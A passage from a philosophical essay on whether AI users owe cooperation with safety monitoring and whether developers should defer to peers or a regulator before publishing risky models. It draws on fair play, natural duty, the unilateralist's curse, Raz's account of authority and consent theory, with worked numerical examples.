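In the invented case of ten million users, the programme's value depends on figures that the case left open. Suppose that everyone must take part and that the records burden each user as much as losing one hour a year. Suppose also that the software flags 90 of the 100 dangerous users and one in every thousand innocent ones, or about 10,000 innocent people. If each of them loses ten hours sorting out the mistake, the total burden is about 10.1 million hours, or 112,000 hours (about thirteen years) for each dangerous user caught. The programme is worth it if catching one dangerous user spares other people at least that much loss, and the loss from a single early death could easily be greater.

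If most of the hundred move to an unmonitored model and the software catches only five, each capture requires 2 million hours, or about 230 years. Each capture would have to prevent roughly six early deaths, at forty years each, to justify that. Klosko requires that the benefits *obviously* outweigh the burdens for the community as a whole. The defence of ancient Melos fails this requirement, in his view, because the city had almost no chance against the Athenian forces besieging it. He thinks no citizen had to join the defence, even though the people of Melos valued their freedom above everything. A monitoring programme that dangerous users can easily avoid fails for a similar reason, however terrible the attacks it aims to prevent.

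These sums concern the whole programme and don't include Ruth's chance of being decisive. Showing that her own records are worthless therefore doesn't excuse a user from contributing; she would have to show that the programme isn't worth running.

Preventing attacks on hospitals or water supplies should easily count as presumptively beneficial, because physical security is one of Klosko's examples. Catching people who share accounts to avoid paying should not count, since most people could live well without it. But the same records can serve both purposes. In *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*, Bieber and de Jongh (2023) argue that philosophers cannot draw a firm line between essential and optional public goods, partly because governments provide arrangements that serve both kinds of purpose at once. They conclude that people who honestly don't want such goods have weaker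 grounds for complaint than most writers suppose.

In a related argument, Klosko concludes that a government that already provides essential goods may also ask citizens to help pay for roads and parks, as long as the whole package still benefits them and remains fair. This reasoning would do little to justify extra uses of AI records. It depends on how hard it usually is to separate the burdens of parks from those of defence, and Klosko allows for exceptions. A company that searches records for attacks can easily choose not to search them for account-sharing.

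A user might insist that she doesn't want the protection. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko notes that refusing a public good differs from refusing a concert ticket, because the person receives the good anyway. One could reasonably ask the user how she would manage if nobody watched for attacks on the hospital she uses.

A burden can be shared fairly without being shared equally. Klosko notes that some soldiers die while others have pleasant duties, and thinks both must serve if the army assigned their tasks fairly. So flagging 10,000 innocent people doesn't show that the programme is unfair, provided everyone was about equally likely to be flagged. If the mistakes fall mostly on nurses who ask about overdoses, or on security researchers, those groups have a complaint. A lawyer with confidential files bears more than a student doing homework, and the programme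 should probably accommodate her. Anthropic's large customers won the right to hold their own records, while people on its consumer plans did not. A law firm's greater need for confidentiality might justify better terms, but its greater bargaining power would not.

### The duty to support just institutions

Rawls came to doubt that fair play binds most citizens, because it is hard to say when they accepted the benefits of a state they were born into. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he relied instead on a natural duty, which people have without doing anything to take it on. The duty requires them to comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us" and to help create just institutions where there are none, at least when they can do so without much sacrifice.

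Simmons asks what it takes for an institution to apply to someone. He imagines an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, set up in Montana, which finds philosophers jobs and distributes its benefits justly. It expands eastward and demands dues from him. He is a philosopher, so its rules cover him, but he does not think he owes it anything. He then imagines that he was born on a reservation for philosophers where the Institute enforces its rules. He still does not think he would have a duty to it, since being born there was not something he did. He would owe the Institute his support if he had joined it or accepted substantial benefits from it, but the duty would then arise from his own actions.

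Without such actions, he argues, an institution's justice gives people a reason to support it wherever they live, so it can't bind a Canadian more closely to Canada's institutions than to equally just ones in Norway. This is usually called the particularity objection.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has defended the natural duty by appealing to how often and how intensely people deal with those who live near them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to submit to common laws. For example, a British driver in France has to follow the rules that settle who gives way on French roads, and she does nothing for justice by keeping to the left. Simmons is not persuaded by replies of this general kind. They seem to imply that if one liberal democracy annexed another and gave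 its people full rights as citizens, those people would owe obedience to the new state at once, which he finds absurd.

The objection is weaker against duties about AI safety. A theory of citizenship has to explain why a person owes something to her own state in particular. For AI, it might be enough that everyone supports some sound programme. If two providers run equally good programmes, a user can do her duty by choosing either. Waldron's reasoning then explains why she must follow the rules of the provider she chose, since its reviewers can't check the other provider's records for danger.

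A company's programme may not be an institution of the right kind, though. It resembles the Institute in Montana, which also appointed itself and wrote its own rules. A law that set the terms for all providers would be a better candidate, especially if the people it covered had some say in it. Even Simmons accepts a natural duty to help create just institutions when doing so is not very inconvenient. So a person who thinks no existing programme deserves her cooperation could still have a duty to help create a better one, for instance by answering a public consultation.

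### From "we ought" to "I ought"

Suppose a car has rolled onto a cyclist and four strangers are standing nearby. The four could lift the car together, but none of them could do it alone. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so it seems that none of them has a duty to lift the car. Yet if they all stand and watch the cyclist die, they have surely failed to do something they ought to have done.

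Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), argues that the strangers hold the duty jointly, although they are not an organisation. To see what it requires, each of them has to ask "What is the best thing we can do?" instead of "What is the best thing I can do, given what the others will do?" The best thing they can do is lift the car. Each then works out her part and has a duty to do it, as long as she has reason to think that the others see the situation the same way. How much one person owes when the others don't help is a separate question.

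Stephanie Collins doesn't think an unorganised crowd can have duties, because duties guide decisions and a crowd has no way of making decisions. Companies and states have procedures for making decisions that belong to the group as a whole. In *Group Duties* (2019), Collins therefore gives the duties in the cyclist's case to the four individuals. Each must act in response to the others with a view to getting the car lifted, perhaps by calling "On three!" or taking hold of a free corner. If the group is already organised, the organisation has the duty, and its members must use their positions to help it comply.

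Elizabeth Cripps takes a middle position in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). She argues that people who could organise themselves to prevent serious harm, without unreasonable sacrifice, have a collective duty to do so. The duty is collective in a weaker sense than a company's would be. For Cripps, an individual's main task is to promote effective joint action, which takes priority over what she calls mimicking, or doing what a fair scheme would require if one existed. A person who quietly cuts her own emissions is mimicking, and she may do more good by campaigning.

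Who is right makes little practical difference to the cyclist, but it matters for a public that faces a danger from AI. The four strangers can all see what they should do, but ten million users can't, because they might press for monitoring, for a ban on certain models or for better security at hospitals, and experts disagree about which is best. Until somebody proposes a definite plan, no user has a particular part to play. Collins's objection has most force here. It is more accurate to say that each person should help the others to organise, within reason. She can't do this by sending a company records it hasn't asked for. Once a credible programme exists, it gives each person a part, and joining becomes the natural way to act on what the group could achieve together.

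Each company is already organised, so explaining why it has duties doesn't require a theory of how unorganised crowds can have them. Six companies considering a joint halt could form a group capable of making decisions far more easily than ten million users could, so they have a stronger duty to try.

### The case for vaccination

The moral argument for vaccination combines a shared duty with fairness. When enough people are immune to an infection, it can't spread easily, which protects newborns and others who can't get vaccinated. For measles, about 95% of people need to be immune. One more vaccination barely changes the share of people who are immune.

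Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu, in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* (2018), argue that people have a moral obligation to be vaccinated. They start from the duty of easy rescue, which says that someone who can save a drowning child just by getting their clothes wet ought to do it. Likewise, a community ought to protect vulnerable people from serious disease if it can do so at a small burden to each member. Fairness then requires everyone who can safely be vaccinated to take a share of that burden. Giubilini also defends this argument in his book *The Ethics of Vaccination* (2019). Whether a state may compel people to be vaccinated is a separate question.

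The fair-share argument applies even to a person whose vaccination isn't needed. In a town of 100,000, 5,000 people can remain unvaccinated without bringing measles back. Suppose 2,000 residents have a medical reason not to be vaccinated. That leaves 3,000 exemptions for the 98,000 people who could be. Someone who prefers to avoid a sore arm may be right that the town doesn't need her to be vaccinated, but nearly everyone else could say the same, and there are not enough exemptions for all of them. A lottery could distribute the exemptions fairly. A person who just takes one treats her own convenience as more important than her neighbours'.

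Monitoring, like vaccination, can tolerate a few exemptions. If the companies exempted 3% of users by lottery, an average of three of the hundred dangerous users would escape, and the programme would lose little. Similarly, a town can tolerate a few people who avoid vaccination because they dislike needles, provided they don't all live close together. But exemptions on request would weaken monitoring much more than vaccination, because the dangerous users would want them most. Harmless users therefore have a reason to accept a rule without easy exemptions, even though their own records contain nothing of interest.

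The comparison with vaccination fails in an important respect, because a person who accepts a vaccine reduces a risk that she herself poses and also gains protection. Without the vaccine, she might catch measles and infect a baby before she knows she is ill. Many people who would reject a general duty to contribute to public goods would agree that she shouldn't endanger others when she can easily avoid it.

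A harmless user of an AI model poses no comparable risk, and generally knows this. A thief could steal her password and misuse her account, but better security would remove much of that risk without anyone reading her conversations. The argument for monitoring her must therefore rest on rescue and fairness alone, like the argument for searching airport passengers. A passenger who knows she has no weapon still has reason to accept the search, because the guards can't tell whether everyone who says this is telling the truth. But the search takes only a few minutes and leaves no record of her thoughts. The more data a monitoring programme stores and the longer it lasts, the less it resembles an easy rescue.

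### When companies create the risk

AI companies build and sell the models that attackers misuse, so a user asked to give up her privacy could reasonably reply that the companies should deal with the danger themselves.

If fair play requires each person's share to match what they gain, as Simmons suggests, a company with billions in revenue owes far more than someone who uses its model to plan meals. Cullity argues in *Moral free riding* (1995) that it is not unfair to refuse to support a scheme that is itself unfair or otherwise objectionable, such as a cartel. That could apply to a monitoring programme whose rules mainly protected large companies from smaller rivals.

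Companies can easily take over the monetary costs, such as reviewers' wages and compensation for people whom the software wrongly flags. They can reduce users' loss of privacy but can't take it over, because nobody can be monitored in someone else's place. In the calculation above, the 10,000 mistaken flags account for 100,000 of the 10.1 million hours, so even perfect accuracy would lower the total by only 1%, though it would help the people who suffer most. A design that halved the burden of storage, perhaps by keeping records where the company's staff couldn't read them, would save 5 million hours. If a company could do this but chooses not to because of the expense, users have no obligation to give up the extra privacy for the sake of its profits.

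A user may still have some duty to comply with a safety programme whose terms are unfair, because the people she would help to protect didn't set those terms. Suppose four strangers are trying to lift a car off a cyclist. One of them is the driver, who left his handbrake off, and he lifts with one hand because he doesn't want to hurt his back. The other three must still lift if they can free the cyclist without getting hurt, but they can blame the driver afterwards and make him pay for their torn clothes. Likewise, a user may have to accept a tolerable programme that reduces her privacy for the sake of hospital patients, while demanding that the company improve it. But if the company could protect the patients just as well by withholding one dangerous feature from its model, she doesn't need to give up her privacy to protect them.

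## The view that individuals should defer to a collective decision

Under the principle of fair play, people have to support a scheme only if it is worth its burdens, and people who care equally about safety can disagree about whether it is. They can also disagree about how to handle dangerous work. For example, a developer may sincerely believe that publishing her model will help defenders more than attackers, while everyone else who has built something similar believes the opposite. Some philosophers think she should then let the group or an authority decide whether she publishes it, even if she still thinks she is right.

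### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a team of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

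Everyone on the team may have wanted the best for humanity, but any of them could release the information alone, so the decision fell to whoever was most optimistic about releasing it. The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do more harm than good, and that each person who could release it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake and releases the model is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, or about 23% for five people and 64% for twenty.

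The 5% is an illustration. In the model that Bostrom and his co-authors use, each person's estimate equals the true value of the release plus a random error, so people rarely misjudge a disastrous release but often misjudge a mildly harmful one. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 50%.

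In practice, people's mistakes are rarely independent. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so a danger that one misses, others may miss too. Suppose one in ten harmful models is so deceptive that each developer has a 50% chance of thinking it safe, while nobody misjudges the other nine. Each developer still misjudges 5% of harmful models, but the mistakes are now all about the same deceptive models.

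| People who could release the model | Chance of a harmful release if mistakes are independent | Chance if mistakes fall on the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |

Correlation between developers' mistakes weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes voting less useful. If five developers with independent mistakes decided by majority vote, they would release only about one in 900 harmful models. If they all misjudged the same models, they would release 5% of harmful models, the same as if one developer decided for everybody.

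### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people who are acting for the common good, and who could each act alone, should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways of applying it.

The simplest approach is for the scientists to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But discussion takes time, the scientists may not know who else is in their position, and sometimes sharing the evidence is what they are worried about.

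Someone who can't consult the others can still consider what their inaction would suggest. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably judged the act harmful. She should therefore judge the act as if she knew that her estimate was the most favourable in the group. In one version of the model, where estimates are as uncertain as the value itself, each of four people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

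The remaining way is for people to defer in action without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". People might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because the group would then act on one person's mistakes rather than everyone's. A vote is better because it also corrects some individual mistakes.

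American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

### A developer whose peers think her model is dangerous

Suppose Lena wants to publish a model that anyone can download and modify. Four other groups have built similar models and kept them private because they thought publishing them was too dangerous. Lena has read their arguments and still disagrees.

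If such models are as likely to be safe as dangerous, and all five developers judge correctly 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, the odds that Lena is wrong are nearly 7,000 to 1. The evidence against her is much weaker if the others are poor judges. If each of the four is right only 60% of the time, Lena should trust her own judgement over theirs if she is right more than about 84% of the time. If all four relied on the same flawed test, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion.

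Lena also needs to know why the others kept their models private. If a company did so to protect its trade secrets, its decision isn't evidence of danger. She should also be less confident in her own judgment, since people tend to overrate their own ideas. She could ask the other groups to look for flaws in her reasoning before she publishes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral concern, gives an example of how much this can help. If ten organisations each cut their chance of a mistake from 10% to 3%, the chance that none of them acts wrongly rises from about 35% to 74%.

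If developers still disagree about whether to publish a type of model, they could vote, but it is not obvious who should get one. Counting only those who have built such a model leaves out developers who thought it too dangerous to build, which skews the vote towards publication. It also leaves out everyone an attack using the model would harm. On the other hand, a developer who intends to publish regardless of the result has a weak claim to a say in what the others do.

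Lena might reply that experts already know how to build her model, so publishing it would reveal nothing new. Work on horsepox, a relative of smallpox, gives reason to doubt this kind of reply. Scientists assembled the virus from synthetic DNA and published their work. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) points out that specialists already knew such viruses could be made, but news coverage explained the possibilities to people who would probably not have made the connection. A downloadable model would go further, because users would get a working system without having to build one.

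On balance, Lena should not publish while the four groups' objections stand, unless she has good reason to think that their judgement is poor or that they have all made the same mistake. If she waits and turns out to be right, she can still publish later, whereas she can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Waiting is harmful if defenders urgently need the model, but she could reduce that harm by giving it to them privately.

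### Do rational people need the principle?

One objection is that rational people already allow for the unilateralist's curse, just as sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth. If so, they would not need a moral rule requiring them to defer.

People who can each act alone do better by coordinating. In the 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas imagine that each person sees a green light if an act seems good and a red light if it seems bad, and that the lights are right 75% of the time. When several people can act, they do best if each sometimes ignores a green light, acting on it with some probability between zero and one. If everyone always ignored it, nobody would ever carry out a good act.

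Suppose there are 15 people, the act is as likely to be good as bad, and the possible harm equals the possible benefit. If each person acts whenever their own judgment favors it, someone will carry out a harmful act in 99% of the cases where the act is harmful. The best they can do without communicating is for each to act on a favorable judgment only about 15% of the time. That lowers the chance that a harmful act is carried out to 43%, but they also miss 18% of the good ones. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the act is good or harmful.

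So even perfectly rational people have reason to set up a vote and respect its result. Ordinary people have more reason, because few will work out how often to ignore their own judgement, and they may not know how many others could act.

*It Only Takes One*, a working paper by Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), reports eight experiments on how people actually behave, with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imaginary scenarios, while members of the public played games for money.

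Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a clue and is told how likely it is to be correct. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. A player deciding alone should open B whenever her clue makes it more likely to hold the prize. If a clue's reliability is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, each player in a group of two should insist on B only if her clue points to B and is at least 67% reliable. In a group of ten, the threshold rises to about 89%.

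Lewis and colleagues found that people often acted when the evidence only slightly favoured doing so, even though others might have known more. Participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which led some to hold back even when acting seemed worthwhile. Overall they acted too often, but less so when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

That exception might apply to the heads of a few large AI companies. However, imaginary scenarios and small games are limited evidence of how people behave when their careers and investments are at stake. The curse is probably a greater danger among the many independent developers who could each publish a way around a model's safeguards.

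### Joining as well as refraining

The principle of conformity sometimes supports joining a collective measure, as well as holding back from dangerous work. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to anyone who can "spoil" a joint effort by staying out. In a Norse myth, for example, the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and he stays dead because one giantess refuses.

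A joint halt by the six companies that could build a dangerous model can fail in the same way. If stopping would be best, and each company has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that stopping would do more harm than good, at least one will refuse about 26% of the time. If the other five support the halt, a company that doubts it should therefore take their agreement as evidence that its own judgment is mistaken, and may have a duty to stop even if it remains unconvinced. The principle does not apply to a company that carries on for profit, because it isn't acting on a view about the common good.

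One person who refuses shared monitoring can't make it ineffective for ten million users. She may also be refusing just to keep her illness private, and not because of a judgement about the common good. The principle therefore gives ordinary users little reason to join. A large provider is in a similar position to the sixth company, though, if attackers could move to it when it doesn't join.

The argument for deference can also count against starting a monitoring programme. A company that stores millions of private conversations may be the one most optimistic about keeping them safe from thieves. If other companies have considered the same programme and rejected it as too dangerous for users, their judgement is evidence against it.

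### Dissenters who were right

If everyone had followed the principle of conformity, some of history's most admired people might have given up. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government study of the Vietnam War. Most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general principle of conformity would hold back progress.

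The cases of Tubman and Semmelweis give Lena little support if her peers share her aims and she can't take back what she publishes. The slaveholders Tubman defied did not share her aims, and Semmelweis's colleagues could have tried washing their hands and stopped if it didn't work.

Ellsberg's case is harder, because he also released information that nobody could take back. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the relevant group might include outsiders, such as the American public, many of whom might have voted for the leak. That seems reasonable, since the officials had an interest in keeping the war's failures secret. But including outsiders also makes the principle easier to evade, because a determined dissenter can usually imagine a group that would agree with her. Employees of AI companies who stop work or speak out alone face a version of this problem.

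Bostrom and his co-authors suspect that people remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget many who did harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Even if dissent has done more good than harm overall, that may be because people used to defer too much to authorities such as the Church, and the unilateralist's curse partly made up for it. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did.

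A commenter on the online essay points out that a majority may not represent many independent judgements. If 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% each reach the opposite conclusion independently, the minority may provide better evidence. A group that wants its decisions to deserve deference should therefore encourage its members to argue, even if it also asks them not to act alone.

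### Raz's account of authority

Under the principle of conformity, people should respect a group's judgement, but lawmakers and officials can also claim to decide for them. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Raz asks how one person could be justified in submitting to another's will. He answers that authorities can provide a service. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority's directive binds a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by trying to work out for herself what those reasons require.

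A lorry driver who reaches an old bridge with a sign limiting vehicles to ten tonnes already has reason not to destroy the bridge or kill herself. The engineer who set the limit knows far more about the bridge than the driver can learn by looking at it, so the driver will act better on those reasons by obeying the sign.

Raz calls a directive "pre-emptive" because it replaces a person's own assessment of the matters it settles instead of being weighed against it. If an engineer has set a weight limit for a bridge, a driver who crosses in a heavier lorry because the bridge looks solid is relying on her own judgement about a question that the engineer has already answered with better information.

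In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) explains two further conditions. An authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that apply to the people it directs. A company that makes rules for its own profit may fail to do this. It must also be more important, in the matter at hand, to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. For example, a matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do, but that would not give him authority over whom they marry.

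Even a legitimate authority's directives have limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a manager's instructions may settle which task an employee should do, even if she thinks another would be more efficient, but may not settle what she should do if the task is dangerous or immoral.

### An AI safety agency

Suppose a government agency tests models before their release and receives confidential reports of attacks. It tells Lena not to publish her model. She doesn't know how competent the agency is.

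Suppose that in 100 similar decisions Lena would be right 80 times and the agency 90 times, and that their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 26 models, and the agency would be right on 18 of them. If Lena obeyed only when she agreed, she would be right 80 times, the same as if the agency did not exist. To do better than she would by always obeying, she would need a way to recognise the eight cases in which she is right and the agency is wrong. Feeling confident is not enough, because she may feel just as confident in the other 18.

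Now suppose Lena thinks there is a 60% chance that the agency is competent and right 90% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is understaffed and right only 70% of the time. She should then expect it to be right 82% of the time, so she still does slightly better by obeying. If the two possibilities were equally likely, obeying would give her no advantage. But the kind of mistake also matters. An agency that is right less often than Lena may still be the better guide if it errs mostly by delaying safe models, while she would err mostly by publishing dangerous ones.

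Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they usually can. Evidence that following an authority is sensible may not show that it is legitimate, and people may have no way to weigh better decisions against the value of deciding for themselves. An AI safety agency is especially hard to judge because nobody sees the attacks that would have followed if it had allowed a model's release. The agency could help people assess it by publishing its reasons once that is safe, letting outside experts repeat its tests, and admitting its mistakes. Until then, Lena may have good reason to follow its advice without having a duty to obey.

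The unilateralist's curse provides another argument for obedience. Suppose the agency wrongly approves 10% of harmful models, while each of twenty developers would wrongly publish only 5%. If all twenty decide for themselves and their mistakes are independent, at least one will publish a given harmful model 64% of the time, compared with 10% if they all leave the decision to the agency. So the developers can have good reason to obey an agency that is worse than any of them at identifying harmful models, provided it doesn't block too many safe ones. But this advantage depends on nearly all of them obeying, and any one developer might still do better by ignoring the agency while the others comply.

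The agency has a weaker claim to decide whether users must accept monitoring. It may know much better than they do how many attacks monitoring prevents, but it has no special knowledge of how much it matters to a patient that nobody reads her questions about her illness. A directive that ignored her loss of privacy would not reflect all the reasons that apply to her. She would have weaker grounds for replacing the agency's judgement with her own if it consulted patients and offered them reasonable protection.

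Raz's test also leaves out whether people had any say in who decides. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Suppose an AI company's panel of experts judged models slightly more accurately than an agency created by parliament. If only accuracy mattered, people should follow the panel. But many people would think the agency had the better claim to their obedience, because they can vote out the government that runs it and can't vote out the company. Philosophers who base authority on consent would deny that either could bind people who had not agreed to it.

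## The view that no one is bound without consent

Someone who bases authority on consent would say that an AI safety agency's expertise gives people a reason to listen to its advice, but doesn't oblige them to follow it unless they have agreed to. Similarly, a weather service may know far better than a sailor when it is safe to leave harbour, but a sailor who ignores its forecast hasn't disobeyed anyone.

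The English philosopher John Locke gave this view its classic form in 1689. He held that people are naturally free and that a government has authority only over those who consent to it. Its best-known living defender is Simmons, who also criticizes the arguments that base obligations on fair play and the natural duty of justice.

### Why few people have consented to the state

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison, partly because he thinks that by living in Athens all his life he agreed to obey its laws. Locke also thought that residence could be silent consent. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, disagrees. He argues that consent creates obligations because it works like a promise, which a person makes freely and on purpose. Most citizens never do anything like that. Some swear oaths of allegiance, but usually under threat of punishment. Many vote, but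 everyone assumes that nonvoters must obey the law too, so voting can't create the obligation.

Living in a country doesn't show consent to its authority, because many people can't easily leave, and those who do must live under another state that makes similar demands. The Scottish philosopher David Hume compared a resident to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

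Other philosophers appeal to the consent people would have given if someone had asked. Simmons replies that I don't owe you the price of your land just because I would gladly have bought it last year had I known it was for sale. Imagining that perfectly rational people would agree to an institution shows at most that the institution is good. An AI company that says any sensible person would accept monitoring is therefore arguing only that monitoring is worthwhile, not that its users have consented to it.

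Simmons argues that gratitude doesn't create a duty to obey either. A person may owe some return for the benefits a state provides, but benefactors aren't entitled to decide what that return is. He concludes that few people, if any, have a general obligation to obey the law.

### The duties that remain

Philosophers call this position philosophical anarchism, though Simmons does not want to abolish the state. He thinks people should decide case by case whether to obey, without presuming that they must. They still have duties that don't depend on consent, such as the duties not to kill, assault or steal, and they act wrongly if they stop a decent state from doing useful work. Simmons also thinks anyone may stop a would-be rapist, so even a government with no authority over its subjects can be justified in forbidding rape.

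Lack of consent is therefore no defence for dangerous acts. A chemist who rejects the authority of every government still must not dump poison in a river, and a developer must not publish a working method for stripping a model's safeguards if criminals are likely to use it. But on Simmons's view, someone who endangers nobody by refusing monitoring has no duty to accept it unless she has consented.

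Building or publishing an AI model usually creates a risk of harm rather than certain harm. A sceptic who prohibited only acts that were certain to cause harm would have to permit drunk driving. A developer who can't tell whether her new model would help someone make a weapon can't tell whether publishing it would violate her duty not to harm others. That duty gives her a reason to have the model tested first, even if she never agreed to any testing scheme.

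Senor, in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?*, argues that the remaining duties are too weak. He imagines Jane, an anarchist who avoids the state's benefits as far as she can and refuses to pay tax. If the state has no right to her money, it acts unjustly when it jails her. Since it threatens everyone else with the same treatment, it is hard to call it just, so a duty to support just states gives nobody a reason to pay. Simmons also mentions that disobedience can upset plans other people made expecting compliance, but Senor thinks this reason is easily outweighed. His example is Edmund Gettier, who did nothing wrong in the 1960s when he upset many philosophers' plans with a short paper refuting the standard definition of knowledge.

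Senor's objection is strong against Simmons's account of taxes but weaker against his account of dangerous technology, because Simmons accepts that the duty not to harm others binds people whether or not they consent. However, that duty does not require people who pose no danger to contribute to a safety measure, even when the measure needs their contributions.

Christopher Heath Wellman tries to fill that gap without relying on consent. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), where he and Simmons argue opposite sides, Wellman starts from the duty of easy rescue, which applies even to people who never agreed to it. He argues that obeying the law is each person's fair share of rescuing fellow citizens from the dangers of life without a state.

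Simmons has replied to arguments of this kind that a person might do more good by helping the needy privately. This reply works well against a duty to join optional monitoring. When only half of the harmless users have joined, one more person's records add almost nothing to the search, and she would probably protect more patients by donating an afternoon's pay to a hospital's computer security. The reply works badly for a developer who has discovered a way around a model's safeguards that nobody else knows about, because a donation is no substitute for reporting the flaw.

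### Clicking "accept"

Unlike states, AI companies have their users' agreement to terms. A sceptic who thinks consent creates obligations can't dismiss this agreement just because she dislikes its contents.

She might object that she had no real choice because her work now depends on the tool. But people can give valid consent even when every alternative is bad. A man with appendicitis may die if he refuses surgery, but his surgeon still needs his consent and can get it. The surgeon didn't cause the illness, whereas a robber creates his victim's bad options by threatening to take something the victim is entitled to keep. An AI company that refuses to sell to someone usually leaves her where she was before its offer, so her acceptance of its terms normally counts as consent.

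The argument that users consent by accepting a provider's terms is less convincing once they have reorganised their work around the product. If a small law firm has let its research staff go and the provider then introduces monitoring, the firm can't easily return to its old way of working. The provider encouraged the firm to depend on the model, so it should give the firm time to switch and a way to take its files. If a law made every provider impose the same monitoring, accepting the terms would be little better evidence of consent than living in a country is. The law might still be justified, but its defenders would have to rely on the danger it prevents.

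People also need some idea of what they are agreeing to before they can consent. Tech Trenches' *The Cost of Reading Everyone Just Hit Zero*, a blog post by a developer who builds guardrails for AI systems, describes users accepting terms that nobody opens. A subscriber who hasn't read the contract can hardly complain about the monthly price, because she saw it. She has a better complaint if a clause she had no reason to expect lets strangers read her medical questions. A plain sentence about that clause beside the box where she types would do more to secure her consent than a longer contract.

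Even valid consent to these terms creates only a modest duty, which the user owes to the company for as long as she uses the service. She hasn't promised the public that she will support monitoring in general, and she can't consent for the patient whose notes she pastes in.

### The case for privacy

Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before searching her belongings. Shared monitoring instead searches everyone, including the vast majority who intend no harm, to find out whom to suspect.

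Privacy can be outweighed, though. Many countries require doctors to report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees, and few people think this wrongs the patient. But when a person loses some privacy for other people's safety, those people owe her something in return. They should take no more information than they need, and they should compensate her if she loses a week's work because of a mistaken flag.

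Monitoring may also discourage people from asking lawful questions. A woman who fears that her husband is poisoning her has a good reason to ask about poisons, and so does a crime novelist. If 1% of the ten million users in the invented case each gave up one useful question a year, 100,000 questions would go unasked. If the programme caught 90 of the hundred dangerous users, that would be about 1,100 unasked questions for each dangerous user caught. Most would matter little, but some might concern a symptom that needed treatment.

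The 1% is an assumption, and people may be less cautious than it implies. The man who wrote the Tech Trenches post regards his privacy as already lost, yet he uses Claude every day and says that people type things into chatbots that they wouldn't say aloud. The woman who is afraid of her husband has more to lose than this writer does. The companies could reassure her by explaining, if it is true, that they look for signs of attacks across many requests and that a single question about poison won't lead a reviewer to look at her account.

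The most serious worry is that someone will later use the records for another purpose. Tech Trenches argues that the cost of labor used to protect ordinary people from surveillance, because censors could open any letter but never had the staff to open them all. AI can read everything at almost no cost. Software that searches for attackers could as easily search for a journalist's sources if someone changed its instructions.

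The company that collects the records may not control what happens to them either. The same post describes how a court hearing the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve its users' conversations, including deleted ones. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations.

### TraceTogether

Singapore's government had already asked people to share data for one purpose and then allowed its use for another. In March 2020 it launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby, so that officials could trace people exposed to COVID-19. People could later carry a token instead. Joining was voluntary at first, and the government assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

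The pressure to join grew during the year. The government said it would relax its restrictions only if take-up reached about 70%, and that people would need the app or token to enter many public places. Participation had reached 78% by 5 January 2021, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021).

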